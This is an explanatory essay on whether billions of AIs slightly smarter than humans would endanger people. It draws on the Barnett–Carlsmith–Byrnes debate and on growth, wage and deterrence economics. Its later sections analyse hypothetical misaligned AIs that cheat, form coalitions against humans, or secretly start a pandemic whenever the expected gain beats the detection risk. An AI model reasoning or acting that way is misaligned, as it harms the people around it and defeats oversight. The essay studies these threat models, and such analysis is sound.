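# Whether AI systems slightly smarter than humans would be dangerous to the humans they live among

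## The question and the exchange that posed it

Much of the writing on danger from artificial intelligence (AI) concerns superintelligence, a system so far beyond human ability that it could overpower humanity by itself. AI systems only slightly smarter than people raise a different problem. If billions of them worked, traded and pursued goals alongside eight billion humans, and none could overpower everyone alone, any danger would have to come from the way many of them behaved towards people and one another.

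A few terms recur throughout the debate. A human-level AI is about as able as a capable person across most kinds of work. A slightly superhuman AI is somewhat more able, but still could not overpower humanity alone. An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, including a person or a firm. An AI agent is a model that acts over many steps through tools such as a web browser. An AI is misaligned when its goals differ from those its makers or users intended. In a takeover, AIs gain control of the world against the will of humans. This could happen without superintelligence, because many AIs acting together might be able to do it.

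### Carlsmith's premise

The question took its present form in January 2024, in the comments under the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's essay *An even deeper atheism*. The essay starts from an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a leading pessimist about advanced AI. Yudkowsky holds that human values are fragile, meaning that if a very powerful agent had goals even slightly different from ours and pursued them to the limit, the resulting world would contain almost nothing we value. The stock example is an AI that turns all available matter into paperclips.

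Carlsmith asked why this argument should apply only to machines. People's values mostly agree in familiar cases but can differ in extreme ones. A classical utilitarian wants the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, while a negative utilitarian wants only to reduce suffering. Both would give money to a hospital, but with unlimited power the classical utilitarian would fill the universe with bliss and the negative utilitarian might prefer to leave it empty. If differences that size are enough to ruin the future, then most people are "paperclippers" relative to one another.

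Carlsmith explores this view without endorsing it. He calls the commitments behind it questionable and expects that many humans would do far better with such power than a paperclip maximizer would. The exercise leads him to focus instead on the balance of power, since people with different values have managed to live together partly because no one could become dictator and impose a single set of values on the rest.

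However, a balance of power protects only those who have some power. According to Carlsmith, Yudkowsky assumes superintelligent AIs so strong that humans would have almost nothing to offer in trade and no way to defend themselves. The AIs might bargain with one another, but humans would be too weak to be included. Carlsmith sympathises with the general point that nobody should be surprised by poor treatment if agents "entirely indifferent to your welfare/preferences" hold roughly all the power.

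### Barnett's two scenarios

Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, responded to that last point in a comment on *An even deeper atheism* on 11 January 2024. He accepted the point as stated but argued against a stronger claim that he suspected lay behind it. The stronger claim is that adding powerful agents with different values to the world is against the self-interest of those already there, and that each further addition makes things worse.

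Barnett argues by reductio, drawing an unacceptable conclusion from the claim he is attacking. If humans have values that don't overlap, every child who grows up adds another agent with different values and slightly reduces everyone else's share of power. The stronger claim would therefore imply that ordinary population growth leaves existing people selfishly worse off. Each person would have a larger share of power on an Earth of 800 million people than on one of 8 billion, but Barnett doubts that anyone would be selfishly better off there, mainly because population growth tends to make people richer. He concludes that people should reject, or at least revise, any argument against AI that also implies population growth is bad.

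Barnett then applied the comparison to AIs. In the first of his two scenarios, the Earth holds 80 billion human-level agents, 90% of them AIs. In the second, 8 billion humans live alongside 8 billion AIs that are each slightly smarter than a human and on average nine times as powerful. He doubted that either would be worse for him than a world of 8 billion humans alone.

The two scenarios look different and come to the same sum. Count the power of one human as one unit. In the first, 72 billion AIs hold 72 billion units and the humans hold 8 billion. In the second, 8 billion AIs with nine units each again hold 72 billion, and the humans again hold 8 billion. Humans end up with 8 parts in 80, or 10%, in both. Barnett's example from human history has the same proportions:

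| Change | Before | After | Share left to the original number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human population growth | 0.8 billion humans | 8 billion humans | 0.8 / 8 = 10% |
| Many AIs at human level | 8 billion humans | 8 billion humans and 72 billion AIs | 8 / 80 = 10% |
| Fewer, stronger AIs | 8 billion humans | 8 billion humans and 8 billion AIs with nine units each | 8 / 80 = 10% |

AIs hold the same share of power in both scenarios, but a person who quarrels with one AI faces an equal in the first and an opponent nine times as strong in the second. Because nine units is only an average, a few AIs could also have far more. And adding up individual power ignores coordination, though ten people who act together can usually get more done than ten who do not. Whether 90% of the power is close to the "roughly all" that worried Carlsmith depends a good deal on whether the AIs use it as one party or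 as billions.

The reductio works only against someone who believes that human values diverge, because only then does each new person count as an agent with other values. Someone who thinks that humans share most of what matters can accept population growth and still object to AIs. Even if human values do diverge, it follows at most that a shrinking share of power is no harm in itself. AIs might differ from additional humans in other ways that matter more.

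Barnett named three such differences and said that the details matter a lot. Things could end very badly for him if the AIs were warlike, if they stood outside human culture, or if they formed a natural coalition against humans. The comparison with population growth assumes the opposite in each case. New generations of humans mostly live in peace with older ones, grow up inside the existing culture and depend on its institutions, and don't usually unite against everyone born before them.

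The third exception, a coalition against humans, would change humans' position most. In such a coalition, AIs would act together, as AIs, at the expense of humans as a group. Humans with a tenth of the power may live comfortably among many divided neighbours, as many minorities and small countries do, but a coalition would leave them facing a single opponent with nine times their strength. In his essay, Carlsmith also left open whether AIs would form a natural coalition or find it easy to cooperate.

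Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that people generally care about one another for their own sake, so ordinary population growth mostly adds people who care about their neighbours. He argued that growth would be very bad if every new agent cooperated and told the truth only as long as it benefited from doing so, since the roughly 1% of people with that character already do enough damage.

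Agents like these need not fall under any of Barnett's exceptions. A purely self-interested agent, one that keeps promises and obeys laws only when this serves its own goals, could be peaceable, comfortable in human culture and allied with no one, and still rob a neighbour as soon as it could do so safely. Byrnes has since argued, in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, that artificial superintelligence would lie, cheat and steal whenever it gained by doing so, unless someone invents techniques to prevent it. That argument concerns far more capable systems and does not settle how much harm agents of the same character could do with a modest advantage.

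### Power, and whose good counts

In Barnett's second scenario, the AIs are slightly more intelligent than humans but nine times as powerful. Intelligence is ability at mental work, while power is the ability to bring about what one wants, even against opposition. The two don't always go together. A brilliant prisoner, for example, has very little power, because power depends on money, legal rights, allies and weapons as well as intelligence.

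A slightly superhuman AI could gain much more influence than its lead in ability would suggest if it worked day and night at many times human speed, or ran as thousands of copies. But the same AI would have almost no power if it could not own or sign anything and its operator could switch it off at will. How powerful a population of AIs becomes therefore depends partly on what people and governments permit, at least at the start.

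Some writers doubt that AIs will form a population in this sense. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, and contrast this view with a tendency to treat AI as something like a separate species. Barnett's scenarios assume that AIs hold power in their own right. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the 72 billion units of power in those scenarios would belong to the people and companies that run the AIs. An ordinary person might still be in danger, but from other humans with better tools.

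Barnett's claim also takes the selfish standpoint, in which a person judges an outcome by its effect on their own life, income and safety rather than by what is best for everyone. Barnett made this distinction in the discussion that followed. Someone who cares above all about reducing suffering might think population growth is bad, because more lives bring more suffering, but might still benefit from it personally.

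In the next essay of the series, Carlsmith separates two worries that people often merge. One is that AIs will kill people, steal from them and overthrow their governments. The other is that AIs will gain enough influence to steer the long-run future by their own values instead of human ones. To show the difference, Carlsmith imagines a growing sect of humans who are law-abiding, kind and cooperative, and who spend their own money making paperclips. He stresses that he is not predicting that misaligned AIs will be like this.

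From a selfish standpoint, the sect's members make excellent neighbours, because they violate nobody's rights and an economy with a booming paperclip industry still has jobs and customers. An altruist who looks centuries ahead, however, could regret a civilisation that devotes more and more of its wealth to paperclips. The selfish concern matters far more to Barnett's question than the altruistic one, which is mostly about a time beyond the natural lifespan of anyone alive today.

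An altruist can also be the less worried of the two. In another comment on *An even deeper atheism*, Vasco Grilo compared humans with the Neanderthals, whose disappearance is little evidence that the world took a much less valuable course. In Grilo's view, what arguably matters is whether there are still beings willing and able to increase welfare, human or not. A future in which AIs replaced humanity could meet that standard and still be about as bad as possible for the people they replaced.

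### The level of AI in December 2026

Present AI systems do not fit on the single scale that the phrase "slightly smarter than a human" suggests. They are ahead of the experts in some work where others can check the answer. In November 2026, the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers that had been open since 1859, was proved with AI. *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* (Kahn, 2026) described an industry spooked by the proof and by a report that AI was speeding up AI research.

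AI models have done less well on work that calls for judgement. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, evaluated public models on abilities that matter for AI research (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that the models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also fell short of humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between performance on checkable and on open-ended tasks, and report that expert reviewers firmly rejected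 research papers by leading AI agents.

AI systems also fail at much simpler tasks. In *Humanity’s First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts were grouped into families of four close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across a whole family. Of the wrong answers, 73% involved visual perception. Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so the scores probably understate how reliable these systems are on easy tasks in general. Even so, the systems' abilities are too uneven for anyone to place them at a single level.

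A population of slightly superhuman AIs might well be uneven in the same way, in which case its average ability would be a poor guide to the danger. An AI that was better than any human expert at finding flaws in software, but otherwise mediocre, could threaten anyone with a bank account, while one whose advantage was in pure mathematics would be much less of a threat.

The stage at which AI systems are only slightly smarter than humans might also be short. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if the speed-up AI gives to AI research compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Cotra calls the extrapolation naive, and the rejected papers that Kapoor and colleagues describe are a reason to doubt that AI can yet take over the open-ended part of research. If the extrapolation held, though, the stage would last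 only months, and Barnett's 10% would be falling.

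## Whether more agents make an individual better off

Barnett's comparison of AIs with a growing human population has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If adding powerful agents with different values always makes the people already alive selfishly worse off, then ordinary population growth makes them selfishly worse off.
2. Ordinary population growth does not make them selfishly worse off.
3. Therefore, adding powerful agents with different values does not always make the people already alive selfishly worse off.

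The argument is valid, because one exception is enough to refute a claim about every case. But that exception doesn't show that AIs would be good for anyone.

The argument is also compatible with a weaker claim, that losing one's share of power is a real harm but something else can outweigh it. Barnett defends the second premise this way. Later in the thread, he wrote that the extra income from population growth seems to outweigh the harm from cultural change. He limited this to "current margins", meaning population growth from today's level, and accepted that growth could become harmful at some point. So for AIs to benefit people in the same way, they would have to raise incomes as new humans do, and humans would have to receive enough of the gain. The AIs would also have to be tolerable to live among, which is a separate question.

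### Why more people can mean higher incomes

Most goods are rival, meaning that one person's use leaves less for others. A million office workers need a million computers. But any number of people can use the same idea, such as a spreadsheet program or the design of a vaccine. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) builds a theory of income on this difference, following work for which Paul Romer won a Nobel Prize in 2018.

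A country that doubles its workers, machines and land should be able to double its output without any new ideas, because the new factories can use the same blueprints as the old ones. If the extra people also invent better blueprints, output more than doubles. Economists call this increasing returns to scale.

Jones's simplest model has two main equations. In the first, output per person, *y*, rises with the stock of ideas, *A*:

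*y* ∝ *A*^σ

In the second, the growth rate of that stock depends on the number of researchers, *R*, and on how much they have already discovered:

growth rate of *A* = *R*^λ / *A*^β

Here σ measures how strongly ideas raise output, and λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The larger β is, the faster new ideas become harder to find. When the stock of ideas grows at a steady rate, the right-hand side of the second equation stays constant, so *A* must rise in proportion to *R*^(λ/β). Putting that into the first equation gives:

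*y* ∝ *R*^γ, where γ = λσ/β

If a fixed fraction of people do research, the number of researchers rises in proportion to population, and income per head is proportional to population raised to the power γ. Jones sets γ at one third in his calculations for the United States, so income per head is proportional to the cube root of population.

A tenfold increase in population then multiplies income per head by the cube root of 10, about 2.15, and total output by about 21.5. Each original person has a tenth of their former share of power and a little over twice their former income. The same formula implies that if Earth had only 800 million people, income per head would be slightly less than half of what it is today.

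The gain would take years to arrive. Suppose the number of researchers jumped tenfold overnight in an economy where the stock of ideas had been growing by 1% a year and β was 3. Jones's equations imply that after 20 years, income per head would be about 1.7 times what it would otherwise have been. Half of the eventual gain would arrive within about 13 years, soon enough to matter to most people now alive.

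In the formula, income depends on the number of researchers, not the total population. AIs that only did research would therefore add far more to income than an equal number of new humans, most of whom never invent anything. AIs that did no research would not raise income in this way.

### How firm the exponent is

Jones treats one third as a rough estimate of γ. He estimates that new ideas have added about 1% a year to US income per head since the 1950s, and that the labour force grew at about 1% a year. His estimate of γ also depends on how fast the fraction of people doing research has grown, which is hard to measure because official figures probably miss a lot of research, such as the work of starting a new kind of firm. If that fraction grew by 2% a year, γ would be one third. If it grew by 4%, γ would be one fifth, and a tenfold population would raise income per head by only 58%.

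Estimates of β provide a second check. Jones reports that US data since the 1930s fit a β of about 3 if researchers do not duplicate one another's work, which again gives one third when σ is 1. But β varies widely between technologies. It is about 0.2 for computer chips, where progress has stayed comparatively easy, and 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans. The table shows what different values of β would mean if they held for the whole economy, with λ and σ both equal to 1.

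| β | Exponent γ | Income per head after a tenfold increase in population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 times |
| 2 | 1/2 | 3.2 times |
| 3 | 1/3 | 2.15 times |
| 6 | 1/6 | 1.5 times |

Every row shows a gain, because the model leaves out land and other natural resources, which a larger population has to share. Eden and Kuruc (2024), in *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*, include both the gain and the sharing of resources, and find that a slightly larger population would probably mean slightly higher incomes in the long run. This supports Barnett's second premise for growth from the present level, but a result about small increases is weak evidence about a tenfold one.

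History supports the premise less strongly than theory does. US income per head grew 2% a year, and by Jones's accounting, population growth contributed only about 0.3 percentage points of that. Most of the rest came from better education and a rising fraction of people in research. Neither trend can continue forever, so Jones expects population to matter more in the long run than it has so far.

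Kuruc (2024), in *Population, Ideas, and the Speed of History*, raises a different objection, that a larger population makes both ideas and people arrive earlier. The same number of people may have lived by the time each invention appears, in which case everyone has the same life as before, only at an earlier date. This is a good reason to distrust Barnett's comparison between an Earth of 800 million and one of 8 billion. The objection is weaker for someone already alive when the newcomers arrive, because the dates of that person's life stay the same and more inventions will appear between them.

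Barnett also had to show that the extra income is worth the change in values that comes with new people. He asked whether readers would prefer an America with the values of the 1950s and four times the income per head of the 2020s, and said that, selfishly, he would. This trade is more favorable than the cube-root relationship implies, since income per head would quadruple only if population grew 64-fold. Many women and Black Americans might also refuse it. The example also treats values and income as more separate than they are. Jones cites an estimate that falling discrimination against women and Black Americans added 0.3 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker between 1960 and 2010.

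### What human workers would earn

In Jones's model, everyone earns the average, but once most workers are AIs, the average is a poor guide to what humans earn. Barnett's first scenario has 8 billion humans and 72 billion equally productive AIs. If every agent's work is worth 2.15 times what a human's was before, human incomes still depend on who receives the AIs' pay. The table shows human incomes as multiples of their old level, before subtracting the cost of running the AIs.

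| Who receives the AIs' pay | Humans who own AIs | Humans who own none |
|---|---|---|
| The AIs themselves | – | 2.15 |
| All humans equally, with nine AIs each | 21.5 | – |
| The richest tenth of humans, with 90 AIs each | 196 | 2.15 |

Barnett's 2024 argument, in which AIs hold power in their own right, fits the first row best. That row shows the smallest average gain for humans, but they still earn more than twice what they did before.

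The 2.15 is doubtful too. A company can copy an AI as soon as it has the hardware to run the copy. If an AI can do a job on computing power that rents for $5 an hour, employers have little reason to pay a human more than that for the same work.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which AI can do every kind of work with enough computing power, and computing power keeps growing. Human wages end up no higher than the value of the computing power it would take to replace the worker. Labour's share of national income therefore cannot exceed humans' share of all computing power, counting each human as the computing power needed to replace them. In Barnett's first scenario, if each AI uses one human's worth, that limit is 8 parts in 80, or 10%. It falls towards zero as the number of AIs grows. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) puts capital's share of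 income in developed countries at 20% to 40% historically, which leaves labour with 60% to 80%.

Workers can earn good wages even if they receive only a small share of a huge economy's income, and Restrepo argues that total wages would not fall below their old level. If some workers moved to a zone without AI and produced things as people did before, they would earn the old wage. If workers earned less elsewhere, moving them into the zone would increase total output, which cannot happen in a competitive economy that already uses its workers efficiently. The argument applies to workers as a group, so some people could still lose heavily when AI took over their skill.

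It also assumes that the zone and the AI economy don't need the same resources. If they compete for land or energy, wages could fall. Restrepo points out that the total of wages and land rents would still rise, but someone who rents their home could be worse off.

Restrepo then lets AIs do scientific research, which brings back the effect that Barnett relied on. In this version, the level of technology rises with computing power raised to the exponent 1/β. If β is 3, ten times the computing power eventually makes technology 2.15 times as productive, and the equations imply that wages rise by the same factor. So at least in this model, people who own nothing would still gain from the ideas that AIs produce.

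Barnett has since become much less confident about wages. In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, published in January 2025, he guessed that there was about a 1 in 3 chance of human wages falling below what a person needs to survive within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, here meaning AI that can replace humans in all work.)

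Part of his reasoning is about the short run. AIs can multiply as fast as companies can make the hardware, while factories and railways take years to build, so each worker could have fewer tools and produce less. Suppose wages make up two thirds of income, as in a common textbook model. If the number of workers rises tenfold and the amount of equipment stays the same, the wage falls to 46% of its old level. The 2.15-fold gain from new ideas would only cancel this loss, and it would take decades to arrive in full. A human worker could therefore be worse off for years, even if the economy eventually makes everyone richer.

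Land is a smaller problem at first. Trammell and Patel put natural resources at roughly 5% of income. If that share held while workers and equipment both grew tenfold, the fixed supply of land would lower wages by about 11%, much less than new ideas would add. Barnett worries that new ideas will eventually run out. He calculates that productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. At some point, then, extra AIs would stop producing useful inventions and only compete for land and energy. When all workers are human, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because people die and the remaining workers become scarcer. AI workers would remove that floor, since wages could fall to the cost of powering an AI.

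Economists often answer such fears with the principle of comparative advantage, under which two parties gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Barnett accepts the principle but notes that it doesn't determine how much the weaker party earns. People would always have something to sell, but they might not earn enough from it to feed themselves.

Trammell and Korinek review economic models of full automation and conclude that wages could rise or fall, depending on returns to scale, how much natural resources matter and which kinds of technology improve fastest. The models much more consistently predict a fall in labour's share of income. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that further automation would increase average wages even as it reduced labour's share, though pay might fall in some sectors and inequality would grow.

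The losses may also reach office workers first. In the most extreme case in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a modelling exercise from the AI company Anthropic, AI makes the economy 32% larger by 2030. Pay for cognitive work is 11.5% lower than it would have been without AI, while pay in other occupations grows faster.

People may keep buying some things because a human made or performed them. Concert audiences, for example, might still want a human violinist even if a robot could play perfectly. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell shows that even a mild preference for human work could keep labour's share of income high. Machine-made goods would become so plentiful that doubling them again would add almost no value, while there would never be more than one human worker per person. But he doubts this will happen, because other things, such as natural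 beaches, will also stay scarce, and people could spend the time a human performance takes on far better machine-made entertainment.

### Who would own the machines

If wages are low, most of the gain has to reach people in some other way. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect wages to collapse but living standards to soar, because people can also live on investments, rents and government payments. All three work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all human work as soon as possible. They use Qatar as their model for the future. Migrants make up about 94% of its workforce, and its citizens can retire at 50 on a minimum pension worth over $5,700 a month. Barnett and colleagues calculate that if AIs took the role of the migrants, a tenfold rise in US output could pay every adult more than $150,000 a year from the age of 18.

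The comparison with Qatar changes the scenario. Qatari citizens are rich because they control the state and its oil and gas, and because migrants cannot vote themselves a share. AIs in the migrants' position would hold very little power, whereas in Barnett's 2024 scenarios they hold 90% of it. If AIs keep what they earn, humans can still live on their own capital, provided nobody takes it, but they can't count on the AIs' income too.

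Many people have no capital to live on. Trammell and Patel report that about 25% of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42% held no shares in 2022. The poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in housing. A modest house would gain little value from automation, since it isn't used to make chips or robots. The private companies likely to gain most are largely closed to small investors.

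Governments could tax the owners and share out the money. *Life after work* points to public social spending, which has grown steadily from single-digit percentages of national income in the early 20th century to between 15% and 35% in developed countries. Trammell and Patel agree that redistribution could become easier in one respect, because high taxes would no longer discourage people from working. But owners can move their investments abroad, and could do so faster in an automated economy, where a factory no longer has to be near skilled workers. Trammell and Patel therefore think a workable tax on capital would need most countries to cooperate, and they call the hope of devising one tenuous.

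International cooperation matters even more for people in poor countries. Barnett and colleagues admit that anyone without capital could lead a dreary life or even starve, but they consider the risk quite small "at least for citizens of high-income democracies". Most of the 8 billion humans in Barnett's scenarios are not citizens of such countries. Poor countries have been catching up with rich ones by putting their plentiful labour to better use, and Trammell and Patel expect this to stop working once machines can do the work. A world with billions of AIs might benefit a Californian with a pension fund and ruin a garment worker in Bangladesh, even if the AIs treated both of them courteously.

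### Absolute wealth and relative share

If a person's income does double, they can buy twice as much food, medicine or travel, and for these purposes it doesn't matter if somebody else has become even richer. Barnett meant this when he wrote that people's control over their portion of the universe would grow even as the portion shrank relative to everyone else's.

Extra income helps less with what Trammell's Forethought essay calls "contest goods", such as weapons, lawyers and protection against hackers, whose value depends on how much other people have. In the tenfold case, a person can afford 2.15 times as many hours of a lawyer's time if the price stays the same, but the rest of the world has far more to spend against them. Their share of all legal spending falls to a tenth of what it was. Money also buys less of anything in fixed supply, such as houses on a particular beach, when newcomers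 bid for it. The more often humans and AIs end up in contests with each other, the less the doubled income is worth. It keeps nearly its full value between peaceful neighbours but may be worth very little in a war.

Another participant in the thread objected that Barnett was looking at too short a period. Over a very long future, a slower-growing world would probably reach the same technology eventually, and the people already in it would hold a larger share of the wealth. Growth through newcomers produces the wealth sooner but permanently reduces that share. The objector accepted that adding more humans might be worth this loss at present, but would not say the same of an AI population larger than the human one.

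Barnett replied that he wouldn't live to receive the larger share. He expects to die after a normal lifespan unless technology progresses rapidly, and he does not much care about living on through descendants. Faster progress could raise his income and, through better medicine, lengthen his life.

Whether more agents make an individual better off depends heavily on lifespan, as a rough calculation shows. US income per head has grown by about 2% a year for a century and a half. At that rate, it takes 39 years to grow by a factor of 2.15, so someone who waited that long could have the same income as in the tenfold case, with ten times the share. At 1% a year, which is possible because Jones thinks growth could slow markedly, the wait is 77 years. A person of 50 can't count on living long enough in either case. So from a selfish standpoint, Barnett's reply is a good one for anyone with an ordinary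 lifespan.

But the reply becomes weaker if his hopes for medicine come true. Someone who lives for centuries will still be alive when resources are finally divided, so they will have a selfish reason to care about their share. Trammell and Patel argue that in a fully automated economy, almost everything will eventually belong to those who start out rich, save the most and take the right amount of risk with their investments. AIs that owned property could save a lot, since they would not age and might need to spend little on themselves. If humans started with 10% of all wealth, and their fortune grew by 4% a year while the AIs' grew by 5%, humans would be about 50 times as rich after a century, but their share of the total would have dropped to about 4%.

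Barnett's reply also depends on how dangerous the faster path is. He wrote that he would probably favour slowing down if he shared the view he attributed to Yudkowsky, that advanced AI had a more than 90% chance of causing human extinction. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that much smaller risks should count too. A planner acting for humanity as a whole would give up a great deal to reduce even a low probability of extinction, and might prefer not to build the technology at all if the risk could not be eliminated. Their result reverses only if people can keep getting better off without limit as they consume more. They consider AI that outperforms humans at every economically valuable task and takes control, which goes well beyond a slight advantage. Their planner also counts the welfare of future generations, which the selfish standpoint leaves out. From that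 standpoint, a person of 85 who hopes for a cure has fewer years to lose than a person of 20, and could reasonably accept a risk that the younger one would refuse.

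## Whether purely self-interested neighbours can be lived with

AIs could make people richer and still be intolerable to live among. Byrnes thought Barnett's comparison with population growth hid this problem, because ordinary newcomers are mostly harmless. People disagree about politics, but hardly anyone wants to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere, and a person's normal daily activities do not, on average, leave a random stranger worse off. The exceptions are the roughly 1% of people who deal with others only for their own advantage. In Barnett's first scenario, 90% of all agents could be like this, and Byrnes wrote that he shuddered to imagine the consequences.

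### Barnett's reply

Barnett thinks the world already runs mostly on selfishness, if that includes concern for family and friends. He cites Adam Smith's point that butchers, brewers and bakers supply our dinner out of self-interest. People give little to strangers. In spending data that Barnett has used elsewhere, the median American household spends 3.1% on gifts and charity. If everyone became completely selfish, he argues, charity might disappear, but people would still have to trade and obey the law to eat.

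The danger from self-interested neighbours depends more on their honesty than on their charity, though. A baker can refuse to give away bread without harming anyone, but does a great deal of harm by mixing chalk into the flour whenever customers can't tell. Byrnes agreed that tradespeople work mainly for money, but argued that an economy also needs employees and business partners to act with some integrity when nobody is looking. Even swindlers depend on this integrity, because they need victims who are used to dealing with honest people.

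Barnett answered that selfish people usually do better by being honest. The same parties deal with each other repeatedly, so a cheat gains once and then loses the business of everyone who hears about it. Few criminals can be certain of escaping, and the penalties are severe. Selfish people also want laws against theft because they don't want to be victims themselves, at least until they are strong enough to change the laws together in their favour.

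In a later exchange, Barnett applied this to a human-level AI that wants only to make paperclips. If it steals, it risks imprisonment or deactivation, and either would stop it from making more. If the law lets it own property and trade, it can buy paperclips instead. Barnett concluded that a carefully chosen set of rights would give most misaligned AIs good reasons to behave. He made an exception for AIs whose goals are destructive in themselves, such as one that values stealing for its own sake.

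Byrnes replied that an AI with property could make even more paperclips by secretly starting a pandemic. AIs don't get sick, and an upheaval that ruined some of them would enrich others. He imagined an AI whose human partners were managing their part of a contract badly. If they died, the AI could expect to double its wealth, and it had a 40% chance of getting caught. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes traces his disagreement with Barnett to the common mistake of assuming that an agent that gains by following norms in 95% of situations will also follow them in the other 5%.

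### When a crime pays

The size of that 5% depends on how well crime is policed. Suppose a crime gains 100 and detection costs the criminal 1,000. If the chance of detection is *p*, the expected profit is:

(1 − *p*) × 100 − *p* × 1,000 = 100 − 1,100*p*

This is positive whenever *p* is below 100/1,100, or 1 in 11. In general, a crime pays an agent who has no conscience, and who cares only about the average result, if:

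*p* < gain / (gain + loss)

| Situation | Gain | Loss if detected | Crime pays if the chance of detection is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 100 | 1,000 | 1 in 11 (9%) |
| Criminal with a long, prosperous future to lose | 100 | 10,000 | 1 in 101 (1%) |
| Criminal with little to lose | 100 | 50 | 2 in 3 (67%) |
| Crime too large for the penalty | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 in 11 (91%) |

The second and third rows support Barnett's case for giving AIs rights. An AI that owns nothing, and whose developer will replace it next month, has almost no reason to fear punishment. It would have a lot to lose if it owned property and expected to trade for decades.

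By the same formula, whether a 40% chance of detection deters the AI in Byrnes's pandemic example depends on how much the AI would lose if caught. The AI stands to gain as much as it already owns. If it would lose only that amount, the crime is profitable on average when the chance of detection is below 1 in 2, so a 40% chance does not deter it. If it would also lose future earnings worth nine times its present wealth, the threshold falls to 1 in 11, and a 40% chance is more than enough to deter it.

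A small advantage in ability can matter a great deal when a crime is close to being profitable. Suppose a certain fraud gains 100 if it goes undetected and loses 1,000 if it is caught, and investigators catch 15% of the humans who attempt it. The average attempt loses 65, so a rational human wouldn't try. If a slightly superhuman AI covers its tracks well enough to halve the risk to 7.5%, its average attempt gains 17.5. An AI that works much faster than a human can also examine thousands of opportunities, pass up the risky ones and wait for one that nobody is watching. The overall detection rate would then matter less than the rate in the worst-policed part of the economy.

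Copying also weakens punishment because, if many copies of an AI share a goal, deleting one costs the rest little, and they keep the proceeds of its crime. Governments could respond by holding all the copies responsible. Suppose 1,000 copies each commit a crime with a 1 in 1,000 chance of detection. Investigators would have a 63% chance of catching at least one, and if a single conviction led to the same penalty for all 1,000, the scheme would be a very bad bet. But shutting down every copy of a widely used AI would also hurt the hospitals and businesses that relied on it, so a government might hesitate to carry out the threat.

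Cheap AI policing helps humans, because police can deter criminals without being cleverer than them or catching most of them. If human auditors check one payment in a hundred and recognise every fraud they see, the chance of detection is 1%. AI auditors that checked every payment but recognised only one fraud in five would raise it to 20%, more than twice what the basic case requires.

Deterrence is much weaker against very large crimes, as the last row of the table shows. A court can take at most everything an AI has, including its future. If the AI stands to gain ten times that from a crime, even a 90% chance of detection is too low to deter it. A population of self-interested AIs might therefore bill honestly and still include some that would release a pathogen for a large enough gain.

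Even a small gap in the law would matter in a population this large. Suppose every agent without a conscience finds one safe opportunity for crime each year. At present, the 1% of humans without a conscience would commit 80 million such crimes a year, one for every 100 people. If 72 billion AIs without a conscience joined them, and AIs and humans were equally easy to rob, each agent would suffer about 0.9 crimes a year on average, 90 times as many as before. If the AIs were too well defended and all the crimes fell on humans, each person would suffer about nine a year.

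### How much honesty institutions need

The calculation also assumes that the auditors are honest. In the basic case, a criminal would pay an auditor up to 1,100 to keep quiet, because silence saves the penalty of 1,000 and preserves the gain of 100. A self-interested auditor will accept the bribe unless reporting the crime pays better or a second auditor is checking the first. But large rewards for reporting encourage false accusations, and the second auditor may also take bribes.

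Byrnes develops this objection in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), part of which grew out of the exchange with Barnett. A family with a burglar alarm trusts the company that installed it and, if the company has a good reputation, the people who vouched for it. People also have to trust whoever counts votes, guards weapons and writes the software that collects taxes. In Byrnes's view, these arrangements work because about 99% of people take pride in following norms and will go to some trouble to punish those who don't. A police force can then be 99% honest, and the honest majority has a realistic chance of catching the rest.

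Byrnes's main examples are failures. Foreign powers have given well-designed constitutions to deeply corrupt countries without making them well governed. Decentralised autonomous organisations, which use software rules so that members don't have to trust one another, have achieved little beyond the blockchain in a decade, and hackers have stolen all the funds from some of them. These cases suggest that rules alone are not enough, but they don't show how much honesty is needed, or that 99% is the right figure.

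An experiment with lost wallets gives a better idea of how people behave when theft is safe. Cohn and colleagues, in *Civic Honesty Around the Globe* (2019), handed in more than 17,000 wallets at hotels, banks and other institutions in 40 countries to see whether staff would contact the owner. Staff did so for 40% of wallets without money and 51% of those with some. In the three countries where the researchers also tried a larger sum, about $94, the figure rose to 72%. Purely self-interested staff would have kept the fullest wallets, so conscience affects behaviour. But many people did nothing, which suggests that Byrnes's norm-following 99% are less dependable than the number implies.

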